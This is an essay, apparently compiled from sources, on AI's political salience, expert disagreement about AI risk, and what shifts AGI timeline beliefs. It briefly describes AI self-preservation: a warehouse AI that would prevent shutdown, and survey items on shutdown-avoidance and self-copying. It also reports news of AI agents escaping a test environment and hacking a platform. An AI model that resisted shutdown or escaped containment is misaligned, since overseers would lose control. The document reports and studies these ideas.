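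Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested whether politicians could make AI more divisive. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a speech by a fictional politician who promised to promote AI because it would create jobs, to protect workers because AI would destroy jobs, or to do some of both. The rest read no speech. Everyone then answered questions about policy and could support an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org.

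| Speech | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Balanced | 4 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No clear change |

The speeches changed what people wanted but did not make them more eager to act. They also tended to move people away from their earlier views. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among people who started out pessimistic, and the pessimistic speech raised worries about job losses mostly among people who started out optimistic. If people had been defending a position that mattered to their identity, they should have resisted the opposing speech. Part of this pattern is inevitable, though, because a pessimistic speech cannot persuade people to worry about jobs if they already do.

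The imaginary politician also belonged to no party. That makes the experiment a weak test of political identity, which depends heavily on knowing what one's own side thinks. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen (2003) found that liberal students supported a harsh welfare policy, and conservative students a generous one, if he told them that their own party backed it. Battiston and colleagues' participants in 2024 had no party position to follow. The speeches' effects on policy preferences had also disappeared when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later.

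In November 2023, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians whom AI would help and harm, and sorted them into four groups by their pattern of answers. *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) calls these groups complementers, who expect AI to help workers; substituters, who expect it to replace them; skeptics, who doubt it will have the promised effects; and uncertains. Substituters were more likely to support AI regulation, taxes on automation and limits on immigration.

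According to the abstract of *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, beliefs about AI's economic effects already divided voters along existing party lines. This is compatible with Pew's figures, because two parties can contain the same share of worried people and still disagree about who will lose out. A survey cannot show whether these beliefs affected people's politics or their politics affected these beliefs, and Dolan (2026) points out in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that voters often adopt the views of their chosen leaders. The study's "skeptics" doubted AI's economic effects, but they did not necessarily expect AGI to come late.

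In early 2026, AI was still less divisive than other issues. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 US adults, in which majorities of both parties thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The survey also asked, for each of eight issues, whether Kamala Harris would have handled it better than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but the question probably measures loyalty to the two candidates more than opinions about AI.

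### The parties move apart

By autumn 2026, the parties differed clearly on the dangers of AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares fears of extinction in 2023 with recent fears, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) gives results from September. The table shows these results alongside the earlier surveys. It compares Democrats with Republicans, except in the last two rows, which compare liberals with conservatives.

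| View | Date | Left | Right | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | Feelings |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | Policy |
| Worried about losing own job or hours to AI (workers only) | February–March 2026 | 50% | 32% | Feelings, and partly a forecast |
| Risks of AI are very serious | September 2026 | 53% | 29% | Beliefs about danger |
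| Concerned that AI will end humanity | 2023 | 42% | 45% | Feelings |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity | 2026 | 61% | 44% | Feelings |

Fear of extinction rose by 19 points among liberals and fell by one point among conservatives, so the gap opened almost entirely because liberals became more worried. *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (Hammer, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which a majority of each party thought AI had the potential to destroy humanity. None of these survey questions covered when AGI would arrive.

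### Has dismissing AI become a mark of belonging?

Early in 2026, the best-known political dismissals of AI came from the left. In February Kagan-Kans collected statements from left-wing writers who doubted AI's capabilities and considered language models a kind of autocomplete. *The Nation* had compared the models' knowledge to a calculator's, and the technology writer Cory Doctorow had called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". In the autumn of 2025 the magazine *n+1* had wrongly forecast that AI's rapid improvement would stall.

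Kagan-Kans chose these examples to support an argument, so they do not show how common such views were. A writer for Aftermath who describes themselves as a "hard leftist and gadget lover" rejected the idea that left-wing politics means hating technology, pointing to the left's enthusiasm for high-speed rail and mRNA vaccines. But Bracy, writing as a progressive in *The Critics are Right*, accepted that the left was making itself irrelevant by dismissing AI. The New York Times column *The left need sharper AI politics* suggests that human identity also plays a part, since progressives who dismiss AI's importance often seem to be defending human uniqueness.

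The argument changed in September, after news that AI agents made by OpenAI had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, then resigned and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), published in *The Nation*, called for fear and aggressive regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligence.

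*AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) describes many others on the left who still saw the warnings about AI as "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. The socialist author Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit".

On the right, President Trump called the risks of AI a "hoax" and efforts to limit it a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Welborn (2026), in *AI and the Same Old Politicized Hysteria*, reposted a column in which Victor Davis Hanson accused Democrats of seizing on alarm about AI just before the midterm elections. Hammer called the alarm a moral panic. As recently as June, The American Spectator's *AI* (2026) had described AI as something "the Left loves to hate".

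The two sides were dismissing different things, so they had not swapped places. A writer who calls AI autocomplete doubts what it can do, whereas a politician who calls its risks a hoax may think it extremely capable and expect it to make the country rich. Trump also claimed to be a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, a claim that would make little sense if AI could only finish sentences. The backlash on the right is therefore poor evidence of scepticism about near-term AGI.

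If a view has become a mark of belonging, we would expect people who reject it to face social consequences, and there are signs of this on both the left and the right. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, announced in 2025 that he would post less on Bluesky, a social network popular with the left, because discussing AI there was "really fraught". According to Transformer, a left-wing journalist replied that perhaps they could chase him off the earth as well. On the right, Day (2026) described agreeing with the liberal columnist Ezra Klein about AI as an "embarrassing confession" in *The Left Is Right About AI*.

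Day was partly joking, and neither side has managed to enforce agreement. Day's own magazine, *The American Conservative*, is divided on AI. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reports that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers said they took the risks seriously. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting hostility to AI warnings, so some of it may be less spontaneous than it looks.

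Differences in trust can also create a gap between the parties. When the consultancy Engagious (2026) tested messages about catastrophic risk, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Suppose two people each put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% before hearing such a warning. One thinks company heads are three times as likely to warn of a danger if it is real as if it isn't, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%. The other thinks they would warn of it either way, to impress investors, and stays at 20%. Both reason correctly from their beliefs about company heads, although their politics may have influenced whom they trust.

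Politics could also affect beliefs about AI's capability by affecting how much people use it. A March 2026 poll (YouGov, 2026) found that 71% of very liberal Americans had tried AI, compared with 61% of very conservative ones, but only 18% of the very liberal used it regularly, compared with 28% of the very conservative. Someone who tried a chatbot in 2023, disliked the company behind it and never went back would have missed three years of improvement. Given that experience, they might reasonably believe that AI still invents half its references. It is equally possible that some people stopped using AI because it was bad at the tasks they needed it for.

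## Do careers, money and peer pressure affect what researchers say?

AI researchers know far more about the technology than most voters do, but they also have more at stake. A professor's life's work may lose its value if AGI comes soon, and a company founder may lose investors if it doesn't. There is a little survey data on what AI experts know and believe, but most claims about their motives are based on anecdotes or reasoning about who would gain.

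### Tools or agents?

Experts disagree about the danger from AI as sharply as they do about when AGI will arrive. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training or at least a year's work experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% took part. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading conference, but most of the AI safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

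Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and engineering research better than the best human scientists, which is a much higher standard than matching skilled humans. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table covers seven of these statements, giving the share of all respondents who agreed with each one and each group's average rating.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
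|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing kinds of machine learning can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People overstate the catastrophic risks of AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
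| Advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The group averages are fragile. Judging by the published figures, they come from only seven or eight safety researchers and 14 people in industry.

Respondents who thought AIs would be tools without goals were more likely to think that the risks were overstated and that we could simply turn off a badly behaved AI. Field calls this the "AI as a controllable tool" view. The opposing view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", is that advanced AIs will try to preserve themselves and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Respondents with the tool view generally wanted AGI sooner.

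Correlations between answers do not show that each expert holds one of the two distinct worldviews Field describes. Height and weight are correlated, for example, even though most people are near the middle on both. The average answer to the statement that AIs will be tools was 3.06, almost exactly the middle of the scale. At least a fifth of respondents agreed both that people overstate catastrophic risks and that researchers should be concerned about them.

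Neither view implies a date for AGI. Someone could expect a controllable AGI in 2029, or an uncontrollable one in 2070. The survey included a question about when we *should* build AGI, but none about when it will arrive. The closest item to a question about arrival is the statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, but it combines a belief about timing with a judgement about whether to worry. A researcher who expects AGI in 2060 and thinks preparations should start now would disagree with it.

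### Does unfamiliarity explain doubt?

Many of the experts knew little about the ideas behind the worries. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals whatever their main goal is. For example, an AI told to run a warehouse has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't run the warehouse while it is off. Field found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Another 21% knew it well or fairly well. The survey's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.

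The people who knew these concepts were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Of those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought that AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. Only about two dozen people knew the concept, so that gap could easily be due to chance. Familiarity with the concept correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

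Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. But doubt can also cause unfamiliarity. Few people who think astrology is nonsense could explain what a trine is, because they saw no reason to learn, and learning would not change their minds. Similarly, a researcher who thinks AGI is a fantasy has little reason to read about how to control it. Safety researchers also make the link between familiarity and concern look stronger, since they know the vocabulary through their work and may have chosen that work because they were already worried.

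People can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. 51% of respondents expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation, and 63% barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", so at least about one in seven must have expected the phenomenon while barely knowing the term.

The survey also included an experiment that gives more direct evidence about cause and effect. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; the computer scientist Bill Joy; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose text describes a dramatic near future. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about preventing the malicious use of AI, mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading.

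Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings had no clear advantage over the *WIRED* article. If people doubted mainly because they had never seen the arguments, reading one should have had more effect. Still, the texts took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people got past this stage. With about 22 readers for each text, the survey could have missed a shift of half a point on the five-point scale.

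Some readers understood what they read and rejected it. One objected that trends cannot predict the future, because if they could, that reader would be very rich from the stock market. This is a poor argument against using trends at all, but the disagreement is about evidence, so a glossary would not resolve it.

### Present harms and future AGI

Another respondent thought the most pressing risk was corporations using AI unethically, not AI destroying humanity. This view is common among researchers who study the harm that AI does now, for instance when a program unfairly refuses someone a loan or helps the police identify the wrong person. Other researchers worry mainly about AGI that people cannot control, and each group has an unflattering explanation for the other's views.

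Researchers concerned with present harms often regard warnings about AGI as advertising. The AI Now Institute argues that people who voice fears of extinction have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, because they make flawed products seem all-powerful. It says they also encourage the idea of an arms race with China and reduce the policy debate to whether AI should go faster or slower. This suspicion has also reached the general public. BBC Future published an article called *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* (2026), and a reader discussing it online gave the example of GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI initially withheld in 2019 as too dangerous to release.

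Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres also criticise the ideology behind AGI, tracing its pursuit to a family of movements that they link to twentieth-century eugenics. A guide by Globaia that draws on their work counts the community around the website LessWrong among these movements. Many members of that community concluded that working on AI was the best use of a well-trained mind, and the guide names the billionaire investor Peter Thiel as one of its figures. These connections show who shares certain ideas and who has money, but the age or origin of an idea is not evidence of when AGI will arrive.

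People who worry about AGI sometimes say that researchers who focus on AI's present harms do so to seem respectable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, predicted in 2017 that the heads of prestigious laboratories would keep dismissing fears of extinction as a distraction from "real, respectable concerns" such as biased loan decisions. But seeing a faulty program cut off someone's benefits is reason enough to care about faulty programs.

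Both accounts are conjectures about motives. The claim that one worry crowds out the other is easier to test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about it but did not make them less concerned about present harms. The participants were members of the public, so the result doesn't show whether the two groups of researchers compete for grants or for politicians' time.

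### Who gains from short timelines?

A company that is about to build AGI is a better investment than one that might do so in 2060. The AI Now Institute argues that constant promises of AGI have a "market-preserving function" because they keep money flowing into the data centres that the largest companies need. It cites former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever's start-up, which investors valued at $30 billion within a year of its founding although it had no product. Short timelines also help with recruitment, because ambitious engineers would rather help build AGI than improve a search engine.

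Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI, called this "the AI timelines scam" in a 2019 essay. Taylor's examples included the Human Brain Project, whose founder had forecast in 2009 that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years. The project later won a pledge of about €1 billion from the European Union but did not produce the simulation. Fear of foreign rivals can also attract funding. In the 1980s, according to the AI Now Institute, the US government spent a billion dollars on its Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of anxiety about Japan, and the programme failed.

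Taylor was also suspicious of secrecy. One AI organisation claimed that AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, but said it could not publish many of its reasons because they might help someone build AGI sooner. Outsiders could not check the claim. Readers of the essay replied that secrecy is sometimes justified, as it was for nuclear weapons. One suggested that forecasters could at least publish their probabilities and any reasons that were safe to share.

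Taylor's essay combines reasoning about incentives with a few historical cases, but cases chosen to illustrate an argument cannot show how much incentives distort forecasts. One reader objected that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines, and that most people he knew who expected AGI soon worked for non-profits. Another replied that non-profits and universities also have a motive, because people seek their advice more eagerly when a technology seems both powerful and dangerous.

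The boosters had strong reasons to exaggerate, but AI still improved faster than most forecasters expected, which is awkward for the essay. Six years later, a participant in the same discussion admitted to having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical and economic effects, and concluded that the boosters had been right about the direction of progress in 2019, whatever their incentives.

### Who gains from doubt?

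Academics may have a motive to think that AGI is far away. In *Why AI experts' jobs are always decades from being automated*, Hoskins (2023) argues that universities reward original ideas, whereas recent progress has come mainly from enlarging and refining the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. If enlarging and refining it is enough to reach AGI, many researchers have spent their careers on methods that nobody will need. Hoskins thinks most of them would rather say that AGI is distant than accept that.

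Hoskins also gives a reason for doubt that doesn't involve wishful thinking. Academics rarely have access to the newest models, which companies test for months before release. In 2023 they were therefore often judging the field by outdated models, and might have been wrong for that reason rather than because of bias.

The essay contains no data, and Field's survey gives its main claim little support. If academics doubted present methods in order to protect their careers, people in industry should have had more faith in those methods. But academics gave the statement that existing methods can produce AGI an average rating of 2.40, and respondents in industry gave it 2.29. This is a weak test, because only 14 respondents worked in industry and few of them may have been at leading AI companies. Field and two colleagues later found in interviews that academics were more sceptical of explosive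 progress than staff at leading companies. That fits Hoskins's theory better, but it also fits the theory that company staff are the ones whose motives influence their views.

Comparing academics with each other would be more informative. In the AAAI's 2025 survey, as the AI Now Institute reports, 84% of respondents thought that neural networks alone were insufficient for AGI. If career interests affect this opinion, it should be more common among people who work on alternatives to neural networks than among equally well-informed people who work on neural networks. Even then, some may have chosen to work on alternatives because they already held that opinion.

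Researchers may be cautious in public to protect their field as well as their own careers. Older researchers remember the AI winters, and several people who discussed Taylor's essay said AI professionals played down AGI because they feared funding would collapse again when the excitement ended. For example, a researcher who privately gives AGI a 20% chance within ten years might tell a journalist only that it is "a long way off".

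Sceptics can also win an audience, since journalists who quote a company head often want a critic as well. But bold predictions of AGI attract readers too, so the wish for attention could push a commentator towards either view.

### Scepticism as a political tool

Companies that want to avoid regulation have often paid to spread doubt about scientific findings. When researchers linked smoking to cancer in the 1950s, tobacco companies promoted the idea that the science was unsettled, so that governments would have no grounds to act. Other industries later did the same over acid rain, global warming and toxic chemicals. ExxonMobil ran publicity campaigns casting doubt on climate change while its own scientists confirmed that it was happening.

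In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, asked whether AI companies might use scepticism about superintelligence as tobacco companies had used doubt about the harms of smoking. He called scepticism "politicized" when people express it publicly for some purpose other than understanding the subject better. He took no position on whether the sceptics were right, and found nothing on the scale of the tobacco campaign. An earlier survey of 45 projects that aimed to build AGI found only two that dismissed concerns about its risks.

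Baum saw hints of politicisation. Some academics seemed to be protecting their field's reputation. The psychologist Steven Pinker's doubts fitted his wider account of human progress, though Baum knew of no evidence about his actual motives. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had expressed scepticism, and both led companies that regulation might harm.

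Baum thought that such a campaign could work even better for AI than it had for tobacco, because many of the experts on AI also build it, as if tobacco agronomists were the main authorities on whether tobacco causes cancer. Unlike tobacco companies, AI companies also own search engines and social networks. Uncertainty about superintelligence would also be harder to resolve, because there is no superintelligence to study.

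The comparison with tobacco is limited because the tobacco companies were disputing measurements, whereas someone who doubts that AGI will arrive by 2031 is disputing a forecast. Doctors could count smokers with lung cancer, just as laboratory experiments can show how carbon dioxide traps heat. The history of tobacco shows that companies will manufacture doubt when it is profitable, but it doesn't show that any particular doubt about AGI is false.

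Events since 2018 have supported only part of Baum's concern. The heads of AI companies now mostly predict that AGI will arrive soon, and Meta (formerly Facebook) says it intends to build superintelligence. Schmidt was one of the few people who correctly predicted how fast AI would advance in mathematics. A company that needs huge investments gains little from doubt about whether its technology will work. It may still benefit from doubt about the *risks*, which is separate from doubt about when AGI will arrive, and by 2026 industry insiders were among those promoting hostility to AI warnings.

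Baum noted that companies might instead express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their concern for the environment. If a company's doubts and its warnings can both serve its profits, neither is good evidence of what its leaders believe. Internal documents would be better evidence, as they were for tobacco and oil companies.

### The smoke-filled room

Researchers might also keep quiet about AGI because they are afraid of looking foolish. In his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Yudkowsky based this idea on an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley.

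In 1968 Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let white smoke in through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. When all three people in the room were real participants, someone reported it in only three of the eight groups, although in some of the others the smoke was thick enough to make people cough. Lumen Learning, a publisher of free textbooks, reports that after four minutes 75% of the people on their own had acted, but only 12% of the groups had.

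If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and ignored one another, at least one would report it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone actually reported it in 38% of groups, so being together had a large effect, even though the experiment was small.

There are two explanations for why people in a group might appear calm about a possible danger. Yudkowsky thinks that they hide their alarm to avoid embarrassment. Latané and Darley leaned towards the view that they see others looking calm and conclude that there is no danger. Peer pressure would change what researchers say about AGI under the first explanation, and what they believe under the second. The surveys by AI Impacts favour the second, or else sincere doubt with no peer pressure, because researchers in the 2016 survey answered individually and their combined forecast was still 2061. A better test would be to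 ask researchers for a date in private and then again in front of their colleagues.

The smoke experiment may also be a poor guide to real emergencies. Skeptoid, a podcast about popular misconceptions, quotes a study of video recordings from several countries, which found that bystanders usually intervene in public fights and that somebody is more likely to help when more people are present. But AGI is more like the experiment's faint white haze, which is much harder to recognise as an emergency than a fight is.

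### Has there been a fire alarm for AGI?

Yudkowsky points out that a ringing fire alarm is weak evidence of a fire, since most alarms are false. He thinks it works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks silly for leaving. He argues that no sign short of AGI itself would make it socially acceptable to be alarmed about AGI, because people could dismiss any AI achievement by saying the task had turned out to be easier than it looked.

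Yudkowsky's evidence was mostly anecdotal. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced one. These cases show that even leading experts can miss what is about to happen, but Yudkowsky chose them because they show this. Herbert Simon made the opposite mistake in 1960, when he expected machines to advance faster than they did.

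Yudkowsky also recalled a conference at which a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers. One said that AI would not score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" must be the trophy. Programs reached about 90% in 2019, probably just after the deadline. Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel's confidence had come from a wish to calm the audience, not from any model of progress. But researchers could have good reasons to think AGI is far off and still be unable to predict which specific tasks AI will master within two years.

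Grace (2021) doubts that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes, even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats while an alarm rang. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop in Manchester, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks embarrassment slows people down but does not stop them. As evidence accumulates, a few people risk looking foolish, which makes it easier for others to speak.

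Events from 2023 to 2026 fit Grace's account better. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, many of the best-known AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival. People were clearly able to admit alarm about AI without waiting for AGI. The median Metaculus forecast for AGI also moved decades closer. Yudkowsky had allowed for shorter timelines, but he expected that it would still be hard to guess how many more breakthroughs AGI needed, and experts do disagree about that.

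He was also right that no single achievement would settle the matter. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a typical example of an achievement that could serve as an alarm if people agreed beforehand on what it meant. AI reached that standard in 2025, and in spring 2026 the median expert on the LEAP panel still gave 2050 as a date for AGI. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, had proposed his own warning signs, which he called canaries. A reply on a discussion forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, objected that there might be too little time to prepare once they appeared.

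How well Yudkowsky's argument holds up depends partly on when AGI arrives, because he expected the confusion to last "until very near the end". Alarm became respectable in 2023, when scientists spoke up. He was not far wrong if AGI comes five years after that, in 2028, but he was well off if it comes 27 years after, in 2050.

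## What changes people's minds about AGI timelines?

Telling people that AI will soon take over most work hardly changes when they expect it to happen. Months of paid debate also did little to change the views of forecasters who disagreed about the dangers of AI. New AI results have shifted some people's timelines by years, but the best-documented cases are specialists who already followed AI closely.

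### Being told a date

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether an early date for advanced AI alarms people more than a late one. They randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups, according to *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), a summary from Menon's university, UC Merced. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group read no date.

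Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income.

Earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned or more supportive of these policies. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups, people who had read any of the warnings were more concerned about unemployment than those who had read none, but they wanted the same policies. Hearing that experts expect AI to take jobs seems to raise concern a little, whatever date they give. Zhang had reported a similar result in a 2022 paper subtitled "Threat of Automation Does Not Change Policy Preferences".

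UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) found that only the 2060 warning significantly raised worry about job loss by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 was more believable than 2026, though the result could also be a sign of denial if people found 2026 too frightening to accept. But a sensible person in March 2024 could easily doubt that AI would replace nurses within two years, and would have been right.

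The warnings' different results may also be due to chance. With about 610 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations between two groups. If every warning had an effect close to that size, one could easily reach statistical significance while the others just missed it.

Participants' own estimates of when jobs would disappear barely changed, which is the result most relevant to timelines. Menon and Zhang call these beliefs "stubborn", but a paragraph about unnamed experts is weak evidence, so a small change may have been the right response.

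### Do nearer events feel more real?

Menon and Zhang based their experiment on the theory of psychological distance, which holds that people think abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, unlikely, or happening to people unlike themselves, and concretely about things that are close. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks about love and celebration, but the day before, about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. A warning about 2026 should therefore make a worker picture the redundancy meeting, while a warning about 2060 remains a general idea.

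The experiment does not refute this theory, because the warnings hardly changed people's estimates of when they would lose their jobs. Someone who reads a forecast of 2026 and still expects 2050 feels no closer to the event. A proper test would have to shift these estimates, then check whether people's worry changed too.

Calderon and colleagues provide stronger evidence against the theory. They tested it on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions, using a questionnaire that asks people to choose between a concrete and an abstract description of everyday actions. For example, locking a door can be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". Distance in time made people's choices more abstract by only 0.08 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.92 in the original experiment.

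With an effect size of 0.92, a random person thinking about the distant future would give more abstract answers than a random person thinking about the near future roughly 74% of the time. With an effect size of 0.08, this falls to 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Distance in space and unlikelihood had even smaller effects.

Calderon and colleagues measured abstract thinking, not worry. But according to the theory, distance affects what people do by making them think more abstractly. If distance has so little effect on abstract thinking, the theory gives little reason to expect a large effect on worry. People may still have ordinary reasons to worry more about 2026 than 2060, such as planning to retire in 2040.

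### Arguing with opponents

Four months of debate in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament changed few minds, even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. In the end, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

The superforecasters and experts also still disagreed about dates. One question was when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to catch it out, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and quickly learn an old video game. Hadshar reports a final median date of 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. A 14-year gap remained after the debate, but these medians don't show how much wider it had been before.

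Karger and colleagues write that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as probability theory requires. They also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about its long-term risks. People who think most others agree with them have less reason to reconsider.

Some participants blamed the format when they discussed the results online. One said they had often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Another doubted that written comments suited such complicated subjects and had wanted to discuss them on calls. A third wondered whether dividing people into teams had encouraged "tribal stubbornness". One reader said that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many of the people who might have persuaded others had left.

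The way the organisers phrased a question could affect people's estimates far more than any argument. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 50,000", instead of percentages. The effect on forecasters was probably smaller, because they are more used to probabilities. But if the format matters so much, a small change in someone's estimate is weak evidence of whether an argument persuaded them.

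### Looking for the source of the disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023, with a smaller group and video calls. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the project, which brought together 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The sceptics doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, but did not necessarily doubt that AGI was near. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

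| | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of AI that beats humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The worried group lowered its estimate by a fifth, but many participants said the arguments had not caused the changes in their estimates. Misunderstanding cannot explain much of the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The two groups agreed about whether very capable AI would arrive this century but disagreed about what would happen afterwards. Their predicted dates for AI taking over from humans were 405 years apart.

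Each side reasoned from a different starting point. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. The worried group also trusted arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

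People have good reason to distrust long arguments. If each step of a five-step argument has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before, the whole argument has only a 33% chance (0.8⁵). But a conclusion can be true even if one argument for it fails. A reader of the results also pointed out that anyone who predicts something unprecedented needs several steps to explain why the future will differ from the past, whereas a sceptic can just point to the past.

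The institute asked both groups for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and preferred those that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close, on average, only 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between the groups. To raise someone's probability of a catastrophe from 0.12% to 20%, evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and few discoveries by 2030 could be that decisive.

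Disagreement may be less stubborn when opponents can run experiments together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. But scholars rarely abandoned their original theory, and these self-reports may be biased in their favour. The scholars could also get results within the project, whereas nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades.

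### Seeing results

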